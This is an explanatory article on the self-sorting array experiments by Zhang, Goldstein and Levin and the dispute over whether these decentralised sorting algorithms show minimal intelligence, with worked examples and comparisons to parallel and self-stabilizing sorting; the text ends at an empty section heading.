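# Do Sorting Algorithms Show Intelligence? The Self-Sorting Array Experiments and the Dispute over Attributing Cognition

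## What the researchers did to the sorting algorithms

A sorting algorithm is a fixed procedure that puts a list of items in order by comparing and moving them. Bubble sort, insertion sort and selection sort are three of the simplest. Each takes a few lines of code, and students often learn all three in a first programming course, but they are too slow for serious work on long lists. Bubble sort goes back at least to 1956, when the actuary Edward Friend described it in a computing journal.

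Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin rewrote these algorithms so that each number in the array (a list with numbered places) moves itself, then deliberately broke some of the numbers. They posted the study as a preprint around the turn of 2024 and published it in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* in August 2024. They concluded that the arrays get around obstacles and show tendencies nobody programmed, and they called this a minimal form of intelligence.

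The dispute is over whether a few lines of code, understood for decades, can do anything that deserves to be called intelligent. Zhang and colleagues use "intelligence" in a minimal sense, roughly the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and they set consciousness aside. Some critics reply that the behaviour is ordinary computation, others that the goals exist only in the observer's description. Much of this argument depends on small details of the set-up, such as what information a number's rule uses before a move and how the researchers score progress.

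### Why sorting

Levin is a synthetic biologist at Tufts University. Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026) describes some of the laboratory work that made his name, including clusters of human cells that swim and start repairing damaged nerve tissue, and flatworms that grow two heads after a chemical bath and keep doing so when cut up. His theoretical ideas are more contested. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026 he wrote that his latest paper had drawn more pushback than any other unpopular position he had taken. That dispute concerns his "Platonic space hypothesis", a proposed explanation of emergent behaviour. The sorting experiments came earlier and don't depend on the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues accept that everything in their arrays follows from the rules.

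The researchers wanted a toy version of morphogenesis, the process by which a body takes its shape. In 2012 Vandenberg and colleagues reported that they had changed the voltage across cell membranes in embryos of the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* by disabling a molecular pump. The tadpoles developed a wide range of facial defects, some of which later went away. Levin stresses in *Bioelectric networks* (2023) that the organs move along new paths, and over different distances, until the frog has a normal face.

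The array is a drastically simplified model of a face. Each number stands for a piece of tissue, and its value indicates where that tissue belongs along the axis of the body. A shuffled array represents a tadpole with its eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong order.

The other attraction was transparency. When a tadpole does something surprising, the cause may be a mechanism that biologists have not yet found. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025) notes that earlier research had left it unclear how the animals detect a facial defect or what triggers the remodelling. A sorting algorithm is only a dozen lines of code, so if an array does something unexpected, the explanation has to lie in rules that anyone can read.

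Nobody is sure how tadpole tissue detects that it is in the wrong place, and this is the most puzzling part of the biology. It is also where the analogy is weakest, because each number's value in the array serves as its rank, and the rule compares values directly. So the experiments can't show where such information comes from, only what may follow once the parts have it.

### The three textbook versions

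In the ordinary form of all three algorithms, a single program reads the array and moves the numbers. The array 3 4 1 2 is short enough to trace by hand.

Bubble sort goes through the array from left to right, compares each number with the next, and swaps the two if the left one is larger. It repeats this until a whole pass produces no swaps.

- First pass: 3 and 4 are in order. 4 and 1 swap, giving 3 1 4 2. Then 4 and 2 swap, giving 3 1 2 4.
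- Second pass: 3 and 1 swap, giving 1 3 2 4. Then 3 and 2 swap, giving 1 2 3 4.
- Third pass: nothing moves, and the program stops.

Insertion sort treats the left end of the array as a sorted part that grows by one number at a time, the way many people arrange a hand of cards. It starts with 3 alone. The next number, 4, is larger and stays where it is. Then 1 swaps leftwards past 4 and 3, giving 1 3 4 2. Finally, 2 swaps past 4 and 3 and stops to the right of 1. This takes four swaps, the same number as bubble sort.

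Selection sort searches the whole unsorted part for the smallest number and swaps it into the leftmost unsorted place. Starting from 3 4 1 2, it finds 1 and swaps it with 3, giving 1 4 3 2. Among the remaining three numbers it finds 2 and swaps it with 4, giving 1 2 3 4. It checks the rest and makes no more swaps. Two swaps are enough because a number can move any distance in one swap, but the program has to do a lot of searching.

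### Handing the rule to the numbers

Zhang and colleagues dropped two assumptions that computer scientists normally make about sorting: that a central program moves the items, and that every move it orders takes place.

The researchers gave each number its own copy of the rule to remove the central program. They call a number with its rule a *cell*, and a sorting algorithm in this form a *cell-view* algorithm. At each time step, every cell has a chance to move, and the run ends when none can. The three versions differ in what the rule reads and how far a cell can move.

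| Cell-view version | What the rule reads | Possible swap partner | When the cell swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Values of the left and right neighbours | Either neighbour | The left neighbour is larger, or the right neighbour is smaller |
| Insertion | Values of all cells to the left | Left neighbour only | All cells to the left are in order and the left neighbour is larger |
| Selection | Value of the cell in one target place, at first the leftmost place | The cell in the target place, at any distance | That cell is larger; if it is smaller, the target shifts one place to the right |

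(One caption in the study has the insertion rule wait for the cells on the *right* to be in order. This looks like a slip, since another caption describes the left side as the part that always stays sorted.)

The cell-view bubble sort takes three time steps to sort 3 4 1 2. At first, only 4 and 1 are neighbours in the wrong order, so they swap, giving 3 1 4 2. Now two separate pairs are out of order, and both can swap in the same step, giving 1 3 2 4. In the last step, 3 and 2 swap, giving 1 2 3 4. Parallel bubble sort is an old idea. In 1972 Nico Habermann described a version, now usually called odd–even sort, in which alternate pairs of neighbours compare and swap at once.

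Cell-view insertion sort hardly differs from its original. The cell 2 at the right-hand end has to wait until 1 has moved to the front, because until then the cells to its left are out of order. Selection sort changes much more. The first swap is still the textbook one, in which 1 takes first place from 3 and the array becomes 1 4 3 2. But 3 and 2 now both target second place, and no central search establishes which of them is smaller. If 3 moves first, it takes second place from 4 (1 3 4 2), then loses it to 2 (1 2 4 3), and has to swap with 4 again to reach third place. The sort then takes four swaps in total, compared with two in the original.

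All three versions lack a central controller, which is a weaker property than locality. Only the bubble sort cells can fairly be described as acting on local information. An insertion cell may read almost the entire array, and a selection cell stores a target from one step to the next and can swap with a cell at the far end.

### Frozen cells and mixed arrays

The researchers next dropped the assumption that every move the algorithm calls for takes place. A *frozen cell* does not start moves. Other cells can still displace it if it is *movable*, but an *immovable* frozen cell takes part in no swap at all. Suppose that in 3 4 1 2, under the bubble rule, the cell 1 is frozen. If it is movable, the cell 4 next to it can still start the swap, and sorting continues. If it is immovable, the array stays exactly as it is, because under this rule no number can get past a neighbour that cannot be swapped.

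Zhang and colleagues froze up to three cells in an array of 100 and compared the cell-view versions of the algorithms with the textbook ones under the same damage. They added nothing to the rules to handle frozen cells. The code doesn't check whether a neighbour is frozen or whether a swap improved anything. This omission matters to their argument because they count what the array does at a frozen cell as an ability that no one wrote into it.

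Because each cell carries its own sorting rule, cells in the same array can follow different rules. The study calls a cell's rule its *algotype*, and an array with two or more algotypes a *chimeric array*, after the biologist's chimera, an animal with cells from different lineages. Zhang and colleagues assigned the algotypes at random. The rules don't take algotypes into account, so a bubble cell beside a selection cell reads only its neighbour's value. The researchers still found cells of the same algotype next to each other more often than they had expected, and counted this as another unprogrammed tendency.

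### How the study keeps score

*Sortedness* measures progress. It is the share of cells that are larger than the cell just before them. The first cell has no predecessor, and counting it as in order gives a finished array the full 100%. For an array of n cells:

sortedness = (cells in order with their predecessor) ÷ n

In 3 4 1 2 only the 1 is smaller than the number before it, so sortedness is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

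The *monotonicity error* counts the failures instead:

monotonicity error = number of cells smaller than the cell just before them

The error for 3 4 1 2 is 1. If no value repeats, the two measures give the same information. The study uses the error mainly to describe the disorder left when an array with frozen cells stops moving. Neither measure shows how many swaps between neighbours are needed to sort an array. The arrays 2 3 4 1 and 1 2 4 3 each have one error and a sortedness of 75%, but the first needs three such swaps and the second needs only one.

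*Delayed gratification* is the study's name for a temporary fall in sortedness that is followed by a larger rise. If sortedness falls by y and then rises by x, then:

delayed gratification index = (x − y) ÷ y

The cell-view bubble sort on 3 4 1 2 gives an example, even though the array has no frozen cells. Sortedness starts at 75%, drops to 50% at 3 1 4 2, returns to 75% at 1 3 2 4 and ends at 100%. It falls 25 points and then rises 50, so the index is (50 − 25) ÷ 25 = 1.

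One caption in the study gives the index as the plain ratio x ÷ y, which is always exactly 1 larger than the version with the subtraction. The version with the subtraction fits the published numbers better, because some of the reported averages are as low as 0.24, and a plain ratio can't go below 1 when the rise is larger than the fall.

The *aggregation value* applies to chimeric arrays. It is the share of cells whose neighbour has the same algotype. Taking the neighbour on the right, which the last cell lacks:

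aggregation value = (neighbouring pairs with the same algotype) ÷ (n − 1)

Suppose 3 and 4 follow the bubble rule, and 1 and 2 follow the selection rule. In the array 3 4 1 2, the first and last of the three neighboring pairs have matching algotypes, so the value is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. In 3 1 4 2, the algotypes alternate, so the value is 0. When two algotypes in equal numbers are scattered at random over a long array, the value is close to 0.5.

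### Whether the rewritten versions sort, and at what cost

Zhang and colleagues ran each cell-view algorithm 100 times on shuffled arrays of 100 different numbers, with no frozen cells. The arrays ended up fully sorted, as they do under the textbook versions.

Next they counted swaps and found no significant difference between the cell-view and textbook versions of either bubble sort or insertion sort. The cell-view versions averaged 2,448.8 swaps for bubble sort and 2,482.8 for insertion sort.

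No other result was possible. An *inversion* is any pair of items, adjacent or not, in the wrong order. The array 3 4 1 2 has four: 3 before 1, 3 before 2, 4 before 1 and 4 before 2. When two neighbours in the wrong order swap, exactly one inversion disappears, because every other pair keeps its relative order. An algorithm that makes only such swaps therefore needs as many swaps as there were inversions at the start, regardless of their sequence or whether a central program or the cells make them. An array of 100 numbers contains 4,950 pairs. Shuffling inverts half of them on average, or 2,475, and both reported averages are within 30 swaps of that.

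Selection sort is the exception. Its textbook version needs at most 99 swaps for 100 numbers, since each swap puts at least one number in its final place. The cell-view version took 1,095.5 on average, about 11 times as many as the original, because cells can reach a place and then lose it, as the 3 did above. That is still less than half the number for bubble sort, because selection cells can move more than one position in a single swap.

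Chimeric arrays also sorted completely, in every combination of algotypes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a mixture takes roughly the average of the swaps its two algotypes need alone. This holds well for bubble with selection, which took 1,740.9 swaps against an average of 1,772. It holds only loosely for insertion with selection, which took 1,534.77 against an average of 1,789. Bubble with insertion took 2,476.02 swaps, which is again just the number of inversions.

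The results change when comparisons also count as steps. Zhang and colleagues included them because an organism spends energy on sensing as well as on moving. By this measure, the cell-view bubble sort used 1.5 times fewer steps than the textbook version and the cell-view insertion sort 2.03 times fewer, while the cell-view selection sort used about 1.17 times more. The difference for selection sort is small because the textbook version already makes 4,950 comparisons to find its smallest numbers, so even a thousand extra swaps add relatively little to the total.

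The savings for the other two are harder to accept. Textbook insertion sort makes one comparison per swap, plus at most one more per number to establish that it can stop. For 100 shuffled numbers, that is about 2,475 swaps and no more than 2,574 comparisons, or 5,049 steps. A version in which cells swap only with neighbours, and compare before each swap, needs at least 4,950 steps, so it could save at most 2%. If the saving is twofold, either the study's "traditional" insertion sort must make many comparisons the textbook one doesn't need, or the count for the cells must omit some comparisons.

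Bubble sort gives a hint of which it might be. A simple textbook bubble sort makes up to 4,950 comparisons and 2,475 swaps, or 7,425 steps in all. If we count only one comparison per swap for the cell-view version, it takes 4,950 steps, and the textbook total is exactly 1.5 times that. But cells also make comparisons that don't lead to a swap, as 3 and 4 do in the first step of the example, and a full count would include them.

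Zhang and colleagues suggest that cells save steps because they stop comparing once they reach their target position. Bubble cells have no target position, so they can check that they are in order with their neighbours only by comparing again, and they must keep doing so as long as the neighbours may change. Given these numbers, the study's claim that two of the three algorithms run more efficiently without a central controller is doubtful.

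## The case that self-sorting arrays solve problems

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) base their argument that the arrays are intelligent on how the arrays respond to obstacles. They take this test from William James, an American psychologist of the late nineteenth century, and it doesn't require the arrays to be efficient.

### James's test

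In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James compared iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going the short way round its edge. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet if nothing stands between them, but if someone builds a wall, he climbs it or finds another way. His end is fixed and he can change his path indefinitely, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether it leads to the magnet "depends on accidents". James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay lodged under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which explores until it finds the rim.

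James concludes that the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them are "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality".

James also describes a laboratory test that resembles the frozen-cell experiments more closely than Romeo's wall does. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Two of James's contemporaries, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that a mere trigger mechanism would only have waved the stump about, so the spinal cord must act for a purpose. James reports their reasoning without endorsing it. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test when they froze cells, disabling a part that normally does the work and checking how much of the sorting still got done.

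Zhang and colleagues sum up James's idea as "competency to reach the same goal by different means". This paraphrase omits his claim that the idea of the goal helps determine what an intelligent agent does before it reaches that goal. James doesn't think a useful result is enough to show intelligence. He points out that most people attribute digestion, plant growth and animal development, the process that the sorting arrays model, to automatic mechanisms, even though all three are useful.

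The researchers keep the outward sign, a fixed end with varying means, but drop the requirement that the agent have an idea of that end. They do this because they want a definition that an observer can apply from outside to things that can't report their ideas, and because they want to keep it separate from arguments about consciousness. As a result, they can't simply borrow James's authority. He offered the test as a way to recognise mind, and they use it on systems that nobody believes have such an idea.

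### The argument step by step

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. A minimal goal is a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite disturbances. The system need not know about it or want it.
2. People can't tell how well a system copes with disturbances just by looking at its parts. They have to disturb it and see.
3. Zhang and colleagues disturbed the sorts with frozen cells. The arrays still made progress towards order, and sometimes sortedness fell for a while before it rose further.
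4. No line of code tells a cell what to do about a frozen cell, or to accept a temporary loss for the sake of a later gain.
5. The arrays therefore have some problem-solving ability that nobody wrote into them.

The argument starts with cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A thermostat brings a room to a target temperature despite draughts and open windows, and engineers can describe this without supposing that it wants anything. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, suggests that simple circuits of this sort are the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. A sorted array can plausibly be called a goal in this sense, because an undamaged array of 100 different numbers ends in the same order whichever of the roughly 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders it starts in.

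A ball in a bowl also ends up in the same place from many starting points, so the argument depends on how the arrays handle obstacles as well.

The second step gave the researchers another reason to choose familiar algorithms. They think people who understand a system's parts, or even built them, too easily assume they know what the whole can do. As far as the researchers know, nobody had checked whether a sorting algorithm would backtrack to get around a faulty item, perhaps because the usual versions have no faulty items. They acknowledge that unreliable computing is already a field of research.

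This step is more convincing as advice than as a principle. Anyone with the rules and a pencil can work out what a short array will do when one cell is frozen, and a computer can do the same for an array of 100. The result was surprising because nobody had asked the question, and nothing in the arrays seems to have prevented anyone from predicting it.

The third step matters most to the argument. Filings on a card never move away from the magnet in order to get closer later, and Zhang and colleagues argue that no strategy of always reducing error could produce such a move. A drop in sortedness followed by a larger rise therefore looks more like Romeo's behaviour than the filings'. But a system that moves at random will also sometimes retreat before it advances. To rule out that explanation, they checked whether arrays with more frozen cells backtracked more. They report that bubble and insertion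 sort did, while selection sort showed no clear trend. Sortedness also falls in undamaged arrays, as it did when the bubble rule sorted 3 4 1 2, so much depends on whether the drops are detours round frozen cells.

They add that the algorithms are deterministic, so the arrays can't have relied on random moves to get out of a dead end. The rules are deterministic, but the whole program may not be, because each cell runs as a separate thread and the computer's scheduling can affect which cell acts first. That order can matter, as in the selection sort example, where 3 briefly took second place before losing it to 2.

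### What "not written in" means

Zhang and colleagues describe the cells' rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback". A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour however warm the room gets, while a thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and responds to it.

Calling the sorting open-loop is too strong, because cells compare values before they swap, and their later comparisons reflect earlier swaps. An open-loop sort would carry out a fixed list of swaps without looking at the numbers, and no such list could sort both 1 2 and 2 1. The cells do, however, lack any measure of the array as a whole.

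The researchers suggest that this may be an advantage, and the array 3 4 1 2 supports their suggestion. Under the bubble rule, the array's only possible first swap lowers sortedness. If the rule allowed only swaps that raise sortedness, the array would stay at 3 4 1 2 forever, but without that restriction it sorts itself.

The missing feedback weakens the comparison with tadpoles, however. Zhang and colleagues stress that a tadpole's scrambled face rearranges itself through closed-loop control, in which tissue reduces its distance from a target. Levin likewise holds that pursuing a goal requires mechanisms to measure the present state, store the desired one and reduce the difference. Nothing in the array stores a desired order or measures the distance to it. Unless a system can have a minimal goal without these mechanisms, the arrays only resemble systems that have goals. The researchers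 hold that it can, which fits their definition, since that depends only on what a system can reach.

They write, "There is no magic here, of course." So "not written in" means that no instruction mentions the behaviour and no programmer intended it, not that the rules fail to explain it.

They make the same point about living things, whose behaviour has to be consistent with the physics of their smallest parts. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the arrays merely because they follow rules, since the same reasoning would rule out human intelligence. But a falling stone also obeys physics, so the comparison gives no positive reason to call the arrays intelligent. For that reason Levin turns to a wider theory about when words like "intelligent" are useful.

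### Levin's framework

Levin's 2022 framework, usually called TAME, treats cognition as a continuum. His main argument comes from evolution and development. He finds it implausible that parents with no true cognition ever had a child that suddenly possessed it, or that an embryo acquires preferences at a single moment. Bioengineering makes a sharp line even harder to defend, since people can combine living brain cells and robotics in almost any proportion. Levin doubts that there is a specific number of living cells at which a robot's cognition would become real.

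He arranges systems along what he calls an axis of persuadability, according to what it takes to change their behaviour. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires reworking its parts and knowing a lot about them. Changing what a thermostat does only requires knowing how to reset its target. An animal trainer can use rewards and punishments without knowing how the animal's brain stores the lesson. A person may change course after hearing a good argument.

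Experiments should settle where a system belongs on this axis. Levin's rule is that the right description is the one that gives the most efficient prediction and control. He adapts it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. He accepts that the answer depends partly on the observer. In one of his examples, a scientist could in theory get a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts by reading and controlling its neurons one by one. In practice, people train the pigeon, which works because pigeons can learn. The rule can also count against a mental description. A thermos keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but no theory of what it knows improves on thermodynamics, so Levin doesn't say that it knows anything.

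Scientists have traditionally preferred to underestimate agency rather than overestimate it. Under Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, they should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues think this approach treats only overestimation as a serious mistake, and they want estimates of agency to be "correct, not just low". In their view, overestimating a system wastes effort, but underestimating it can mean missing a medical treatment or mistreating something that deserves better.

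Zhang and colleagues don't apply Levin's rule by comparing a goal-based model with a rule-based one, but a rough comparison is easy. For an undamaged array, the goal-based model predicts from any starting order that the array will end up sorted, without following the rule through each swap, of which bubble sort needs about 2,475 for an array of 100. But if the 1 in 3 4 1 2 is immovable, someone who expects the array to work towards order will expect something to happen, while the bubble sort rule correctly predicts that nothing will. The goal-based model is a useful shortcut, but it fails in some of the cases with an obstacle, which are the cases James's test is about.

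Control is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues had to change the rule to make cells sort in decreasing order, as they did in some mixed arrays. The direction of the comparison could count as a setting, like the dial on a thermostat, but a cell can't be trained with rewards or punishments. The array seems to belong near the clock and the thermostat on Levin's axis, which is consistent with calling its intelligence minimal.

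The framework has another standard, which may suit the sorting study better. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) argue that a way of describing systems should lead to new discoveries, which is much harder than explaining results afterwards. Looking at sorting as behaviour did lead Zhang and colleagues to freeze cells and mix algotypes. It also led them to predict that if researchers mix stem cells from two species of flatworm in one body, the worm should develop a patchwork of islands, each with the identity of one species, even if the cells carry no surface molecules that make cells of the same species stick together.

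A biologist could test that prediction, but it goes a little beyond the array results. When all the numbers were different, the clusters of like cells broke up before the sort finished. They lasted only in some arrays with repeated values, where cells with the same number could stand in any order. Whether a worm would keep its islands may likewise depend on how interchangeable its tissue is.

### Complexity and competence

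Zhang and colleagues say that they have found "emergent behavioral competencies and the beginnings of minimal agency" in self-sorting arrays, and that this goes beyond the complexity that simple rules often produce. A short formula can generate a fractal's endless detail, and a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours, can produce patterns that look almost alive. Most such results have nothing to do with intelligence, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this kind of complexity is well understood.

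Levin uses "complexity" for results like a drawing of a fractal, where nothing fills the gap if someone erases part of it. He reserves words like "goal" for systems that return to a particular state after being disturbed. If a salamander loses part of a limb, for example, its cells rebuild what is missing, wherever the cut was, and stop when the limb is complete.

The cell-view bubble sort is close to a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a row of cells that all follow the same rule about their neighbours, so the type of system can't distinguish it from other automata. Any evidence that it has a competence they lack has to come from how it responds to damage.

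Levin and Resnik give a similar answer to the charge that they mistake complexity for intelligence. They say that looking complex or unpredictable is no reason to call a system intelligent, and that only experiments that disturb the system can show which abilities it has or lacks. A sceptic may object that the weather must then be intentional too, since storms are complicated and hard to predict. The reply is that this can be tested by trying to train the weather. If some pattern of rewards or repeated stimuli changed what it did next, the tools of behavioural science would apply to it, and if nothing worked there would be no reason to use them.

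It's a fair reply, but it counts against the sorting array. Training requires past events to leave a trace that changes later behaviour. Bubble and insertion cells keep only their values and positions from one step to the next, and selection cells keep only those and their current target. An array with the same numbers in the same places, the same targets and the same order of moves will do the same thing every time, however often somebody has frozen its cells before.

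Levin and Resnik list 26 characteristics associated with intelligence, from persistence up to morality, but require only the first two, persistence and plasticity, so a system can count as intelligent without learning. Persistence means continuing towards a goal despite difficulties. Plasticity means reaching the goal from different starting points and being open to having the goal changed. A thermostat meets this minimum but a lump of granite doesn't, so they deny being panpsychists, people who think all matter has some kind of mind. This position is more restrained than the one in Levin's 2022 article, which says that a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics.

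Levin and Resnik don't discuss sorting algorithms, but an array that sorts itself from any starting order and keeps sorting around a movable frozen cell could reasonably be said to meet their minimum standard for intelligence. Its claim to problem-solving, which is higher on their list, is weaker because they describe it as using memory, perception and representation to find different ways to a goal. Zhang and colleagues use "problem-solving" more loosely, to mean meeting goals despite disturbances. A reader could therefore accept that the arrays have minimal intelligence by Levin and Resnik's 2026 definitions but deny that they solve problems.

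### The study and its popular versions

Levin called his blog post about the study *What Do Algorithms Want?* The journalist Andrea Morris covered the study for Forbes in November 2025 in *The Secret Life of Algorithms*. On Levin's Thoughtforms Life Podcast, *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives* applies the language of drives to the sorting data, and the summary of *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms* lists "hidden goals" among the topics.

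Zhang and colleagues don't claim that algorithms have desires, though these titles might suggest it. They say early on that by "goal" they don't mean a purpose that the system knows about. They consider an ordinary mechanical explanation for the clustering of like cells, that cells with a more efficient algotype reach their places first, and find that some of their results support it. They also list as a limitation that they examined only one emergent behaviour.

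The study isn't consistently cautious, though. In places, Zhang and colleagues describe cells as having "preferences" about their neighbours and gathering with "like-minded" ones. At one point they say that clustering can "aim for a specific parameter value", because the share of matching neighbours levelled off around a particular figure. But they define a goal as a state that a system can reach despite disturbances. Levelling off alone doesn't meet that definition, and they didn't break up the clusters to see whether they would form again at the same level. So some of the popular language began in the study itself, where the wording goes further than the definitions.

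In later interviews Levin has also talked about intrinsic motivation, meaning behaviour that goes beyond what anyone programmed. In 2022 he had already criticised the view that only evolved organisms have motives of their own and that software merely fakes them. He asked whether fish really care about anything, or single cells, or mitochondria, which produce energy inside cells and were once independent organisms. These questions are difficult for anyone who wants a sharp boundary between things that have motives and things that don't, but they don't establish whether a sorting cell has one. The study's own evidence for behaviour beyond the sorting task is limited to the clustering in the mixed arrays.

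## The case that this is ordinary computation

A programmer can accept most of the numbers in the sorting study and still see no reason to call the arrays intelligent. On this view, the arrays' behavior comes from many copies of simple rules running side by side, a kind of system computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, and the only goal is the one someone wrote into the code.

### Whether the researchers changed the subject

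In *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, a March 2026 episode of his podcast ToKCast, Brett Hall (2026) spent an hour on the sorting study. The episode's title also includes the phrase "Bait and Switch". Hall was responding to Levin's interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss. His episode notes quote Levin as explaining that such well-studied algorithms could still hold surprises because "no one ever bothered to look".

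In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, on the forum Hacker News, a listener, vladiim, set out Hall's argument. Once each number is treated as a separate agent, the researchers are studying a multi-agent simulation rather than bubble sort, and people have known at least since John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton from 1970, that simple local rules can produce elaborate patterns.

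This complaint is fair when applied to the claim that nobody had looked, since the cell-view versions did not yet exist. It is less fair to the study itself, because Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that they dropped both the central controller and the assumption of reliable hardware.

The textbook versions also show delayed gratification, which they shouldn't if, as the objection implies, the odd behaviour comes from turning numbers into agents. Zhang and colleagues measured delayed gratification in both versions, with the same numbers of frozen cells. The cell-view bubble sort scored 0.16 higher than the textbook one on average. For insertion sort the difference was 0.03, small enough to be chance, and for selection sort the textbook version scored 2.77 higher. In the textbook bubble and insertion sorts, as in the cell-view ones, the score rose as the researchers froze more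 cells.

Sortedness can also fall temporarily without any damage. Textbook selection sort turns the array 3 4 1 2 into 1 4 3 2 and then 1 2 3 4, so sortedness goes from 75% to 50% to 100%. Textbook bubble sort and insertion sort both start by swapping the 4 and the 1, which gives 3 1 4 2 and also lowers sortedness to 50%.

So Hall's objection fails for delayed gratification, but that doesn't help Levin much. According to the abstract, the cell-view arrays show how each element "can exert minimal agency". If one central program produces the same dips by moving passive numbers around, the dips aren't evidence of agency in the cells.

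For clustering, the objection holds. A textbook sort applies one rule to the whole array, so it has no algotypes that could cluster, and Zhang and colleagues say themselves that the classic version rules out the experiment. What they found in mixed arrays is a fact about a system they built. (vladiim finds it unsurprising that agents with different strategies separate, and models of residential segregation do offer a precedent.)

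Error tolerance comes partly from the textbook algorithms and partly from the cell-view redesign. Textbook sorts with frozen cells still put most of the array in order, but every cell-view version ended with fewer errors than its textbook counterpart. The redesign changed insertion sort only slightly, but cell-view selection sort is better thought of as a new algorithm.

### Sorting between neighbours

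Habermann described a decentralised version of bubble sort in 1972, half a century before the study. In this algorithm, the odd–even transposition sort, processors are arranged in a line, each holding one number and linked only to its neighbours. In 1984, Bitton, DeWitt and colleagues called it a well-known parallel version of bubble sort in *A Taxonomy of Parallel Sorting*.

On odd-numbered steps, the processors compare the numbers in places 1 and 2 and swap them if they are in the wrong order, and do the same for places 3 and 4, and so on along the line. On even-numbered steps, the pairs are places 2 and 3, places 4 and 5, and so on. An array of n numbers is in order after at most n steps. The path of the largest number shows roughly why. Because it is larger than any neighbor, it moves right on every step, after at most one idle step, until it reaches the end. Smaller numbers may have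 to wait behind larger ones, but these delays never push the total past n steps.

On 3 4 1 2 the procedure goes as follows.

- Step 1: 3 and 4 are in order, and so are 1 and 2. Nothing moves.
- Step 2: 4 and 1 swap, giving 3 1 4 2.
- Step 3: 3 and 1 swap, and so do 4 and 2, giving 1 3 2 4.
- Step 4: 3 and 2 swap, giving 1 2 3 4.

Apart from the idle first step, the cell-view bubble sort went through exactly these arrays, including the one with the lower sortedness.

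The two procedures differ in timing. Habermann's follows a schedule that keeps any number from being in two comparisons at once. Zhang and colleagues' cells have no schedule, so the array is not guaranteed to finish in n steps, but it still ends up sorted.

Zhang and colleagues were also not the first to sort without a fixed schedule of steps. In *Spatial Sorting Algorithms for Parallel Computing in Networks*, OrHai and Teuscher (2011) adapted bubble sort and insertion sort to networks of devices in which long-distance communication takes a lot of resources. They used particle systems and asynchronous automata, techniques they described as physically and biologically inspired. They were interested in speed, and with enough devices working in parallel, the sorting time grew at most linearly with the length of the list, instead of with its square.

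The old and new versions are so similar that an admirer of Levin's work used the old one in place of the new. *Context Completes the Rule* (2025), a programming notebook that sets out to replicate and extend the sorting results, uses the odd–even transposition sort as its "decentralized" sort. The notebook describes each number as a local agent with its own simple goal, but in the code, a single loop goes through the pairs one after another.

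### Correct from any start

Odd–even sort shows how numbers can be sorted without a controller, but not how a system recovers from faults. A separate body of research, going back to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, addresses recovery.

Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, considered networks in which each machine gets information only from its neighbours, so that "local actions taken on account of local information must accomplish a global objective". The designs he knew of could remain in a faulty state once they entered one. He called a system *self-stabilizing* if it is certain to reach a legitimate state in a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever machine moves next.

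His simplest example is a ring of machines that have to take turns, perhaps because they share a device that only one can use at a time. The machine whose turn it is has the "privilege". Each machine stores a whole number from 0 to K − 1, where K is at least the number of machines, and follows one of two rules.

- One special machine has the privilege when its number *equals* its left neighbour's. Its move is to add 1, going back to 0 after K − 1.
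- Every other machine has the privilege when its number *differs* from its left neighbour's. Its move is to copy that number.

In a ring of three machines with the numbers 0 1 0, the first machine is the special one and the last counts as its left neighbour. All three have the privilege, which the designer wants to avoid. If the second machine moves, the ring becomes 0 0 0 and only the special machine has the privilege. It adds 1, giving 1 0 0, and the privilege passes to the second machine, then to the third, and continues round the ring indefinitely. If the first or third machine moves first instead, that also leaves only one machine with the privilege. No machine counts the privileges or checks whether the ring has recovered.

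Zhang and colleagues think it remarkable that their arrays cope without monitoring their progress, and Dijkstra's ring of machines surprised him too. In *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973), he recalls wavering for months between looking for a solution and trying to prove that none existed. His first design relied on a central "demon" to choose which machine moved next. He then asked whether the machines could manage without it, and answered, "Amazingly it does without any further refinements." His keywords for the 1974 paper include "self-repair" and "harmonious co-operation", but he explained the behaviour with a proof and drew no conclusion about minds.

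Other computer scientists later applied the idea to sorting. The *Comprehensive Self-Stabilization Bibliography* lists a 1998 conference paper by Alari and colleagues called "Self-stabilizing distributed sorting". *Self-stabilizing Algorithms for Sorting and Heapification* (2008) presents an algorithm that sorts a chain of processors with no common clock in time proportional to the length of the chain.

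These precedents cover only part of what Zhang and colleagues did. Self-stabilisation guarantees recovery from bad states, provided that every machine still follows its rule when its turn comes. If the second machine in the ring above stops moving, the privilege reaches it and stays there forever. A frozen cell is a fault of this kind. Dijkstra's idea therefore accounts for an undamaged array that sorts itself from any starting order, but it does not guarantee anything about an array with broken parts.

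### Bubble sort with a faulty judge

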